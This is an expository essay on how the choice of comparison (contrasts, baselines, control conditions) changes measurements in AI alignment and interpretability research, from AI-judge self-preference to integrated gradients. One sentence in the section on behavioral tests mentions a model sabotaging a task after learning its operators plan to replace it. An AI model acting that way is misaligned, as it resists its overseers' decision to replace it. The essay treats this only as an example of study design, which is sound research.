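# How the choice of comparison shapes measurements of AI alignment

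## What a contrast is and why choosing one gives researchers latitude

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of the research involves measuring things such as which words in a prompt led a model to its answer, which of its internal parts carry out a task, or whether it misbehaves under pressure. These measurements are usually differences between a result for the thing under study and a result for something else, such as a blank input, a reworded prompt or another model. Researchers choose what to compare against, and a different choice can reverse a finding.

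One example comes from research on AI judges, language models that developers often use to grade other models' answers. Several groups had reported that these judges favor their own answers, a tendency called self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-examined those reports in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. To test one judge, Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B, they used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. They chose questions that Llama had answered wrongly and a rival model had answered correctly, showed Llama both answers, and recorded the probability that it would vote for its own. A perfect judge would score zero. Llama averaged 35.5%, which looks like a marked bias toward its own answers.

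Then they replaced Llama's wrong answer with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Llama voted for its own wrong answers only 0.3 percentage points more often than for these, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.418). Llama itself had not changed, but this comparison shows no detectable self-preference on the exam, only poor judgment on questions Llama cannot answer.

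Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, still appeared biased under the new comparison. It voted for its own wrong MMLU answers 65.4% of the time and had a surplus of 23.3 points. On a programming test, the new comparison also changed the ranking of the eleven judges. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest raw rate, 50.1%, but a surplus slightly below zero, while Qwen2.5-72B had a raw rate of only 25.8% but the largest surplus, 10.3 points. A developer looking for the most biased judge would pick Qwen2.5-3B by raw rate and Qwen2.5-72B by surplus.

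The new comparison also requires choosing whose wrong answers to swap in. Roytburg and colleagues tried three rules and averaged the results over three datasets. For Llama-3.3-70B, the surplus was 4.4 points using wrong answers from all available models, 13.5 points using only models that picked the same wrong option, and 2.1 points using only the two models closest to it in accuracy. They call the results directionally consistent, which is true for this judge, but the size of the surplus varies about sixfold. For Llama-3.1-8B, the surplus was below zero under all three rules, so the conclusion that it shows no self-preference looks fairly safe.

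### Outcome here minus outcome there

A contrast is the input, internal state, response, model or condition that a researcher compares with what they are measuring. In the first version of the Llama test, the contrast was a perfect judge's score of zero, and in the second it was Llama's own behavior toward other models' mistakes.

Statisticians have a standard notation for this. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on work by Donald Rubin, insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Let *u* be the unit under study (a pupil, a plot of land), *t* the treatment and *c* the control. *Y* is the outcome. The effect of *t* on *u*, relative to *c*, is then

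$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

"The effect of *t*" with no *c* attached is an unfinished phrase. The notation also makes it easy to see what happens when a researcher swaps the control *c* for another control *c′*. The measured effect moves by

$$[Y_t(u) - Y_{c'}(u)] - [Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)] = Y_c(u) - Y_{c'}(u).$$

The treatment term cancels, so the whole shift comes from the difference between the two controls. In the Llama case, the first effect is 35.5 − 0 and the second is 35.5 − 35.2, where 35.2 measures how Llama handles other models' errors. All alignment measurements depend on *c*, although some are not causal effects in Holland's sense and some methods use the contrast for more than a number to subtract.

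Holland's main concern was that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which he called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A pupil who spends fourth grade in a new arithmetic program cannot also spend it in the old one. Researchers who study language models can largely avoid this problem, because they can run the same frozen model on one input and then on another, starting from the same state each time. This gives them an advantage over researchers in most other sciences, but they still have to decide which *c* to use.

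Sometimes the contrast is part of the question. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested models for social bias both by asking about each demographic group separately (should the school hire Mary?) and by making the model choose between groups (Mary or James?). Its score for the gap between groups runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for equal treatment. On one benchmark, DiscrimEvalGen, Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.77 in favor of women when it had to choose and about zero when it considered each group alone. Neither number is wrong, because an employer who screens applicants one at a time asks the model a different question from one who ranks them against each other. Other changes of contrast do spoil a measurement, and researchers have to argue case by case which kind of change they have made.

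### The parts of a language model

Most of the contrasts in alignment research involve a model's internals, so a little vocabulary is necessary. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer contains attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a further block that transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to a running total for each token, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer *l*, then in simplified form

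$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ is the combined output of the heads and $m_l$ the output of the other block.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. They differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same while it is in use. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Roytburg and colleagues read Llama's votes from the probabilities of the tokens that stood for each answer.

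Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. It changes the model's weights, and developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

### Five places where the choice arises

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Integrated gradients, one of the best known, measures those contributions relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that is supposed to contain nothing of interest, such as a black image.

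In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on an original prompt and on a corrupted version, such as the same sentence with a name changed, then copies activations from one run into the other to see which ones change the answer. The results are sensitive to how the prompt is corrupted. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites this as a reason to ask, before drawing any conclusion about a model's mechanism, how much that conclusion depends on how the researcher measured.

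A contrast pair is two examples written to be opposite in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest and an instruction to lie. Researchers can use the difference between the activations the two examples produce in a model as a steering vector, which they add to the model's activations to change its behavior. They also use contrast pairs to train probes, which are simple classifiers for a property like dishonesty.

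A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Fine-tuning on these pairs raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so what the model learns depends on the rejected answer as well as the preferred one. Evaluators make a similar choice when they pick a single anchor model and rank many other models by how often each one beats it.

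Behavioral tests need a control condition. If a model sabotages a task after reading that its operators plan to replace it, the researcher has to know how often it sabotages the task without that news. There are many ways to write that control.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists ran into the general problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make during a study, often with several defensible options: how much data to collect, which observations to exclude, which conditions to combine and which to compare.

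"False-Positive Psychology" shows what this latitude permits by reaching an impossible conclusion, that listening to a song can make people younger. Students at the University of Pennsylvania listened to a song and then gave their birth dates. Those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental track (p = .040). The data were real and the statistics legitimate. But the paper's initial write-up left out a third group, who had heard a children's song, and didn't mention that the difference was not significant (p = .33) without an adjustment for the age of each student's father.

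They then measured the problem by simulating 15,000 samples. The basic design had two conditions with 20 observations each. All the observations came from the same normal distribution, so every significant result was a false positive. A researcher with one fixed test would get a false positive 5% of the time at the usual threshold of p < .05. The simulated researchers were allowed several analyses and counted as successful if any of them was significant.

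| What the researcher could vary | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two correlated outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per condition after a first test failed | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
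| All four | 60.7% |

Choosing a contrast means choosing which conditions to compare. On its own, this freedom raised the false-positive rate more than any of the other three. With a low, a medium and a high condition, the researcher could test any of the three pairs or a trend across all three conditions. Four independent tests would produce at least one false positive 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), but the actual rate is lower because these tests share data.

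The 61% figure doesn't carry over to alignment research. In the simulation, the true difference was zero for every pair of conditions, and only noise made one pair look better than another. With enough data, all the estimates would shrink toward zero. The two contrasts in the Llama test have different true answers, so a million more exam questions would only make both estimates more precise. Large samples are easy to collect from a language model, and they keep chance differences small. But they don't make false positives rarer, since a researcher with the same freedoms would still cross the p < .05 threshold about as often, and they don't make the result depend any less on the choice of contrast.

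### A single analysis can still depend on the data

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that latitude in analysis can be a problem even when no one tries many tests and publishes what works. If *y* is the data and φ is the analyst's choices, the resulting test is *T*(*y*; φ). An analyst who fixes φ before seeing the data is running an ordinary test. One who computes *T* for many values of φ and reports the best is fishing. Gelman and Loken thought that most researchers do something else, which they write as *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). The researcher runs one test, in good faith, but would have found a different test just as natural if the data had come out differently.

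One of their examples involves the choice of a contrast. A 2013 study reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, based on comparing days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Another study in the same journal that year, on fertility and voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. If the first team had seen a lot of red in the opening days of the cycle, they could have switched to days 17–25 as the comparison and truthfully said they were following the literature, without feeling that they had made a choice.

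Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to fault researchers for what they would have done with different data, because a p-value already depends on data nobody had. It is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, so anyone who relies on one has to consider how those other data would have been analyzed. Gelman and Loken also believed the researchers who said they had not searched their data for a significant result, and said that the problem is worst where effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy.

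The same thing could easily happen in alignment work. A researcher might write a set of honest and dishonest prompts, find that the resulting steering vector does nothing, decide that the prompts were badly worded, and rewrite them until the vector works. Each step is sensible, but the paper describes only one set of prompts. Findings can also depend on a contrast that researchers use by convention. If everyone in a field uses a black image as the baseline, nobody has tuned φ to the data, but the findings still hold only relative to a black image. Showing that a result is sensitive to its contrast therefore doesn't show that anyone exploited the sensitivity.

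### In what sense the choice is hidden

The methods section usually names the baseline, describes the corrupted prompts or prints the control condition. But researchers do not explain why they chose this contrast over the alternatives, or show what result an alternative would have given. Marcuzzi and colleagues make the same point about bias benchmarks, where the choice between separate and head-to-head questions is "rarely controlled for explicitly".

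The evidence is weaker for research on model internals. *Position* (2026) calls on interpretability researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It includes an audit of ten hand-picked papers and an extension to thirty, and neither found any sections devoted to those assumptions. But the extension relied on abstracts and metadata, and both audits covered assumptions in general, so they support the point about contrasts only indirectly.

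Readers can't be relied on to think of the alternatives that a report leaves out. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people data analyses by an AI agent. Participants who saw a single analysis with an extreme result leaned toward that result more than those who also saw alternatives. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely named a specific analysis choice that the agent had not already shown them.

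*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that switching language models or prompts can change the conclusions of a study in computational social science. The paper recommends multiverse analysis, which means running a study under every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. This method remains rare in the field, partly because every added choice multiplies the computation required.

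## When a changed contrast asks a new question and when it spoils the measurement

If two teams study the same model with different contrasts and get different results, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have measured different things. There are four common explanations: the new contrast changed the question, it introduced an irrelevant difference, it was so strange that the model stopped behaving normally, or one of the teams had too little data.

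This example and its numbers are invented. A team wants to know how much a user's profession changes what an AI assistant will say about drug doses. They put "I am a doctor" in front of 2,000 dose questions and find that the assistant gives a full answer 80% of the time. They can't conclude much from this figure alone, because the assistant might give everyone full answers at that rate. So they try several contrasts.

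| Opening of the contrast prompt | Questions | Full answers | Effect of "I am a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a nurse" | 2,000 | 70% | 10 points |
| "I am a teacher" | 2,000 | 45% | 35 points |
| "I am a teacher and I'm worried about my father's pills" | 2,000 | 60% | 20 points |
| "I am a xq##vt" | 2,000 | 5% | 75 points |
| "I am a librarian" | 20 | 60% | 20 points |

### Telling the four reasons apart

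The effect of claiming to be a doctor rather than a nurse differs from the effect of claiming to be a doctor rather than a teacher because the two are different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, including what the researcher compares with what. A researcher can test for a change of estimand by checking whether the gap between the two effects measures something meaningful in its own right. Here the gap is 25 points, which is how much more often the assistant gives a full answer to someone claiming to be a nurse than to someone claiming to be a teacher. More data or cleaner prompts would not remove it. Both effects are correct, and the team can report both as long as it states which comparison each one uses.

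Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write out an estimand that researchers usually leave implicit. They study the search for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly carry out a particular task. Take a component *e*, an original prompt *x* and a corrupted prompt $x_{corr}$. The score $S(e, x, x_{corr})$ is the change in the model's output on *x* when a researcher patches in *e*'s activation from $x_{corr}$. The importance of the component is then the average score

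$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x_{corr}) \sim D}\,[S(e, x, x_{corr})],$$

where *D* is the distribution from which the pairs of prompts come. The contrast is part of the definition, so a component has no importance in this sense until somebody has decided how to corrupt the prompts. In one experiment they corrupted prompts with varying amounts of random noise, and they describe this as changing the experimental question.

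The worried teacher's prompt introduces a confound, a feature that differs between two compared cases along with the feature under study. It differs from the doctor's prompt in both the profession and the sick father. To isolate the effect of profession, the team can add the father to both prompts. Suppose the assistant gives full answers to 95% of the questions that begin "I am a doctor and I'm worried about my father's pills", compared with 60% for the worried teacher. The effect of profession is then 35 points, the same as without the father. The 20-point difference in the table combined this effect with a 15-point effect of worry in the other direction. If the effect of profession had instead been 10 points with the father in both prompts, the father would have changed how much the profession matters, and the team would have to say which situation they meant.

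Whether a difference is a confound depends on the estimand. A team studying how the assistant treats typical messages from doctors and teachers might keep the worried father, since teachers who ask about doses may well be asking for a relative. So it makes sense to write down the estimand before looking for confounds.

The garbled profession has by far the largest effect, 75 points, but this result is the least trustworthy because the input is off-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on. The team can check whether the garbling disrupts the assistant generally by putting the same garbled opening before questions where the profession should make no difference, such as questions about history. If the assistant stops answering those too, the disruption is general, and most of the 75-point effect is unrelated to doctors.

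A contrast can be off-distribution without looking odd. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-equation standard test case in weather science. Some attribution methods implicitly compare each input with zero. That state never occurs in this system, even though it looks neutral, so the scores describe how an actual state differs from an impossible one. The usual alternative is the average state, which may never occur either.

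The librarian seems to get full answers 15 points more often than the teacher. But with only 20 questions, the librarian's 60% has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily produce the gap. Asking 2,000 questions would test this, because the standard error would fall to about 1 point and a gap due to chance would shrink toward zero. Researchers who can't get more data can use the bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples of the same size from the data they have, with replacement, and repeating the whole analysis on each. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times for circuits in three small language models. On average, two circuits found this way shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. A researcher who changed the contrast and saw a 56% overlap would therefore have no reason to attribute the difference to the contrast.

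Several of these reasons can apply at once. Only a change of estimand leaves both results valid, while the other three require corrections.

### Why this rather than that

Philosophers of science have worked on a similar problem. In 1980, Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the question has more parts than its wording suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists three parts: the fact to explain, a contrast class of alternatives that did not happen, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of answer would count (a cause, for example, or a function). "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "why this one, when that one is straight?" or "why now, when it was straight before?". Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a sample of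 copper that burned green. It takes different answers to explain why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned green rather than not burning, and why this sample burned rather than another.

The contrast can also determine which of two real causes explains an event. Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but it can't explain why India had a famine rather than other countries that also had a drought. The government's failure to store food might explain that. In Lipton's account, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we need a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Steroids can explain why Johnson won a race rather than Christie only if Johnson took them and Christie didn't.

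Lipton points out that this is close to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that share every possible cause except one. Alignment researchers follow the same logic when they build a matched pair, two cases that differ only in the feature under study. Such a pair can't reveal the effect of anything the two cases share. Lipton counts this as an advantage, because a good contrast holds the shared background fixed even when nobody knows everything in it. In the invented example, "I am a doctor" and "I am a teacher" both state a profession, so comparing them won't show whether stating any profession makes the assistant more open.

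Jonathan Schaffer argued that both causes and effects need contrasts. In his formula, *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) gives Christopher Hitchcock's example of Jane, who smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking causes lung cancer compared with not smoking, but helps prevent it compared with heavy smoking. Changing the contrast can therefore reverse an effect's sign as well as change its size.

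Not everyone accepts this. Defenders of the traditional view hold that causation relates only a cause and an effect. They can say that Jane's smoking caused the cancer if she would not have developed it without smoking, and they don't need to specify a contrast. Some philosophers also deny that all explanations are contrastive. Shan reports Paul Markwick's argument that one can want to know what made the copper's flame green without wondering about any other color, and concludes that neither side has won. Alignment researchers don't need to settle the debate, because a measurement that subtracts one result from another has a contrast whether or not all causation does.

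A more worrying possibility is that contrasts make results subjective. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation. If "astral influence" could count as one, the positions of the planets would explain the time of a person's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the question someone asks depends on their interests, which every theory of explanation can accept. The second is that the answer to a fully specified question also depends on someone's interests, which doesn't follow from the first. The invented team was free to choose the nurse or the teacher, but once they had chosen, they couldn't decide whether the effect was 10 points or 35.

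### When no contrast is natural

Unlike these examples, some questions have no obvious alternative to use as a contrast. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, ask why a flagpole is 12 meters high, where the only contrast is "rather than some other height". If the tallest tree at the timber yard was 12 meters, that explains why the pole is no taller, but not why it is no shorter. Lipton proposed looking for the event that is part of the actual outcome's history and missing from the most histories that lead to other outcomes. This requires a way to count the alternatives, and there is no natural list of possible heights.

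"How much does it matter that the user is a doctor?" is equally open-ended, because the answer depends on the comparison. Deleting "I am a doctor" removes the claim to any profession, not just the word "doctor". The resulting message isn't neutral, since the assistant may respond as if to a patient. Suppose the assistant gives full answers to 80% of messages that begin "I am a doctor", 85% of those that begin "I am a pharmacist", and 50% of those that state no profession. The effect of "I am a doctor" is then +30 points compared with no stated profession and −5 points compared with "I am a pharmacist".

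One solution is to make only claims that hold for every reasonable contrast. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, illustrate this with the coat color of guinea pigs. Animals with the gene pairs BB and Bb are black, and those with bb are white. A white animal would have been black with either of the other pairs, so we can say that bb caused its white coat without naming a contrast. For a black BB animal the contrast matters, since it would have been white with bb but still black with Bb. *Causation and contrast classes* (2008) states the general condition that causation is well defined only if a factor counts as a cause relative to all the alternatives in the class or relative to none of them. By this standard, the team can say that claiming to be a doctor makes full answers more likely than claiming to be a nurse or a teacher or stating no profession.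 They can't say that it makes full answers more likely in general, because the claim doesn't hold when the contrast is a pharmacist.

They could also average over contrasts, as in the formula for $\mu_e$, but they would still have to choose the weights. With equal weight on the nurse, the teacher, the pharmacist and no stated profession, the effect is 17.5 points. If 90% of real users state no profession, 5% are teachers, 4% are nurses and 1% are pharmacists, the effect weighted by those shares is about 29 points.

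Knowing the full mechanism that produced the answer wouldn't remove the need for a contrast. Someone who shares Markwick's view might disagree and say that the team should look for the mechanism instead. In a sense the team already has it if they can inspect the model, because the weights and activations are a complete record of the computation. Lipton shows why a complete account can be of little help with an example in which God gives you the full explanation of why your car is belching black smoke. Many of the causes on the list also make the car run, so removing one of those might just stop the engine. You need to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Most of a language model's computation is likewise at work in every answer it gives, so a researcher has to compare this answer with another to find the part that matters for it. The hard case is therefore consistent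 with the contrastive idea, but it also shows that the idea doesn't determine which contrast to pick.

### What readers cannot tell from a single contrast

The concern about contrasts in alignment research rests on a short argument:

1. Measurements of AI models depend on a contrast.
2. Researchers can often choose among several defensible contrasts.
3. Conclusions can differ from one defensible contrast to another.
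4. Researchers usually report results for only one.
5. So readers cannot tell how far a conclusion rests on the choice.

The least controversial claim is that these results depend on a contrast, which follows from how researchers calculate them. The claim that researchers are free to choose the contrast is more open to challenge. One objection is that if everyone in a field uses the same contrast, no individual researcher has a choice.

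Law has a convention for choosing the contrast. Schaffer argued in *Contrastive causation in the law* that courts compare what a defendant did with lawful conduct. Weber and De Bal retell one of his examples, in which a lifeguard naps on duty and a boy drowns. The court asks whether the boy drowned because the lifeguard was napping rather than paying attention. Being away smoking a cigarette is not a relevant alternative to napping, because both are breaches of duty. Lawyers can leave the contrast unstated because they all use the same one.

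The objection is right that a convention makes studies comparable and stops researchers from picking the contrast that gives the most striking result. But the legal convention also has a good reason behind it, since liability depends on what would have happened if the defendant had done their duty. A convention of comparing with zero may have no such reason, as the Lorenz-63 example shows. If the usual contrast contains a confound, every study that uses it will have the same confound, and their agreement will look like replication. Conventions can also leave smaller choices open, such as whose wrong answers to swap in when testing an AI judge for self-preference.

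When changing the contrast changes the estimand, different results don't conflict, because they answer different questions. This is a valid objection to the claim that conclusions differ, and Higgs and colleagues provide unusually clear evidence for it. They knew the equations of the Lorenz-63 system, so they could calculate a separate correct answer for each of three families of attribution methods. Methods that measure how sensitive the forecast is to an input gave scores almost uncorrelated with those from methods that implicitly compare the input with zero (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). Since each family had its own correct answer, this disagreement doesn't show that either was wrong.

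This defense doesn't cover shifts due to confounds, off-distribution inputs or small samples. Even when the estimand has changed, people tend to leave out the contrast when they summarize a result. If the invented team had compared the doctor only with the nurse, they might have announced that claiming to be a doctor has a small effect on the assistant. This could reassure a hospital worried about patients who pose as doctors. But the hospital needs to compare people who say they are doctors with people who state no profession, and that effect is 30 points rather than 10. The hospital would make the wrong decision even though the two numbers are consistent.

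The evidence that researchers usually report a single contrast is less direct. Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers seldom publish circuits with any analysis of how stable they are, but this observation covers more than the choice of contrast and concerns only one area of research. Papers usually do state their contrast, so readers know which question the study answered and can try to repeat it. But a reader who learns that the assistant gave full answers to 80% of doctors' questions and 45% of teachers' can't work out the figure for nurses without a separate test.

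Readers can't judge from the paper alone how much the choice of contrast mattered. If the model and the prompts are public, though, they can try other contrasts themselves, which may take only an afternoon for small models.

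## The baseline in integrated gradients

The invented team in the last section had to write new prompts and run each one to measure the effect of "I am a doctor". Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also needs a baseline to compare the prompt with, although attribution methods seem to need only the original prompt. Many implementations set the baseline to zero by default. *GANMEX*, a paper on choosing baselines for image classifiers, observes that researchers typically treat the choice as an afterthought.

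### What the formula computes

Think of the model as a function *F* that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a single number. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the output might be the probability that the picture shows a goldfinch. If $x'$ is the baseline and $z_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha x$ is a mixture of baseline and input, the attribution of feature *i* is

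$$IG_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(z_\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

The formula follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, at α = 0.5 an even blend of the two, and at α = 1 the real input. The function $g_i$ is the derivative of *F* with respect to feature *i*, or how fast the output rises when feature *i* increases slightly and the other features stay fixed. The integral averages this slope along the line, and the attribution is that average multiplied by the difference between the feature's real value and its baseline value. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the slope at 20 to 300 points.

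Using only the slope at the real input would be simpler, but it can miss a feature's contribution because a model's output often levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so *x* would get no credit for the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 multiplies a distance of 2 by an average slope of 0.5, which gives *x* full credit.

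The attributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i IG_i(x, x') = F(x) - F(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to slope times distance, summed over all features, and adding up those changes along the line gives the total change. If a classifier gives a photo a 95% chance of being a goldfinch and a black image a 1% chance, the pixels' scores add up to 0.94. The method divides the subtraction in Holland's notation among the features, with the input as *t* and the baseline as *c*.

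Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't help anyone choose one. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is near zero, because the attributions then divide up $F(x)$ itself and a reader can ignore the baseline. They also say the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal", because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the attributions might reflect the altered microscope. The paper recommends a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text.

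### Four baselines with the same score

A small example shows how much the first piece of advice leaves open. A shop sells 3 items at $2 each. Its revenue is $f = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is the price and $x_2$ the quantity, so at *x* = (2, 3) the output is 6. The slope with respect to price is the quantity, and its average along a straight line is the midpoint of its two end values. The attributions are therefore

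$$IG_1 = (x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}, \qquad IG_2 = (x_2 - x'_2)\,\frac{x_1 + x'_1}{2}.$$

| Baseline (price, quantity) | Score at baseline | Credit to price | Credit to quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

All four baselines score exactly zero, and each set of attributions adds up to 6, but the share attributed to price ranges from none of that total to all of it.

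A shopkeeper with a fixed price who wants to know what the day's customers were worth should use (2, 0). One who used to give the goods away and wants to know what charging for them achieved should use (0, 3). The second piece of advice seems to favor (0, 0) over both, because it looks the emptiest. Each baseline estimates a different quantity, and more computation would not show which quantity is the right one. A real model has thousands of features, so it usually has far more zero-score inputs to choose from.

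### Black, gray, blurred and random images

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied integrated gradients with a black baseline to an image classifier, Inception V4, and found that the black parts of a killer whale got no credit for the label "killer whale". This happens because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. A baseline of any other single color has the same problem with pixels of that color. They also imagined a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar level of zero would get an importance score of zero, even though it would be fatal.

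As they point out, this follows from using a black baseline to represent missing information. Black pixels then get no credit, even when they are part of the object in the image, such as a whale.

The obvious alternatives also have problems. The average of all the photos in ImageNet, a standard collection, is uniform gray, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, so gray pixels get no credit when it is the baseline. In tissue slides, the average often favors the more common class, according to *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025). Blurring the picture keeps its colors and removes the detail, but it barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbors, so smooth surfaces get too little credit and edges get too much. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried setting every pixel as far as possible from its real value. Every pixel can then receive credit, but the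 resulting image contains a lot of information about the original, so it is a poor way to represent missing information.

A random noise baseline matches the input image only by chance, at scattered pixels. However, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that a noise image is as unlike the training data as a black one. They suspect there may be no baseline that suits every input and stays close to real data.

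A real example from the training data avoids that problem, at least at the baseline itself, but the attributions then depend on what the example contains. If the baseline for a tumor slide is another tumor slide, the features that indicate a tumor largely cancel out. "Contrastive Integrated Gradients" therefore compares tumor slides with patches from slides without tumors.

One can also average over many baselines. Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients, which draws baselines at random from a distribution *D*, usually the training data:

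$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,g_i(z_\alpha)\right].$$

Each draw takes one baseline and one random point on the line between it and the input. The attributions now add up to the output minus the average output over *D*. Pixels of any color can receive attribution, because even a black pixel differs from the same pixel in most other photos. The method needs more samples than a single baseline does to give stable results, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. Sturmfels and colleagues also ask whether it only postpones the problem, since someone still has to choose *D*. In the shop example, averaging the results for the baselines (2, 0) and (0, 3) gives (3, 3), which answers neither shopkeeper's question.

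### How much the choice matters, and how anyone can tell

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect on 500 ImageNet photos. It compared three methods using DiffID, a quality score where higher is better. Guided integrated gradients replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the model, and the paper proposes the spectral version.

| Method | Zero image | Mean image | Blurred image |
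|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero image with a blurred one nearly doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients. The baseline also affects which method does best. The spectral version does best with a zero or blurred image, and the guided version does best with the mean. Ordinary integrated gradients comes last with two of the baselines and second with the other. Each method has a different best baseline.

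Most quality scores also depend on a comparison, which is a weakness here. A typical test removes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the model's output falls, so whoever runs the test must choose what replaces them. Goh and colleagues ran such a test on 1,000 photos and found that a noise baseline beat a black one, with scores of 21.5 and 23.6 on one classifier (lower is better). But their test replaced the pixels with random noise, which may have favored the noise baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when their blurred baseline did especially well on a test that blurred the pixels it removed.

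Judging attributions by eye is no more reliable. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after altering the top left corner of each image so that its brightness revealed the answer. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, produced neat outlines of the digits. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner the network was using, although this looks wrong to a person.

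### Text has no black image

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and there is no obvious embedding for "no word here". Researchers mostly use one of three embeddings as the baseline. The zero embedding sets all the numbers to zero. The padding embedding belongs to a filler token that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch. The mask embedding belongs to a placeholder that replaces some of the words in the training text of models such as BERT and RoBERTa.

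Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero embedding because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the extreme case of an unimportant word. They accept that it isn't a valid input. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token instead of padding. Training never adjusts the padding embedding, so it could lie close to some words by accident, but the mask has replaced many different words during training and shouldn't be especially close to any of them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask, and tests whether the model's output for each baseline is near zero. For texts of up to 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 with a baseline of masks and 0.69 with a baseline of padding. With a single token, neither output was close to zero (1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding).

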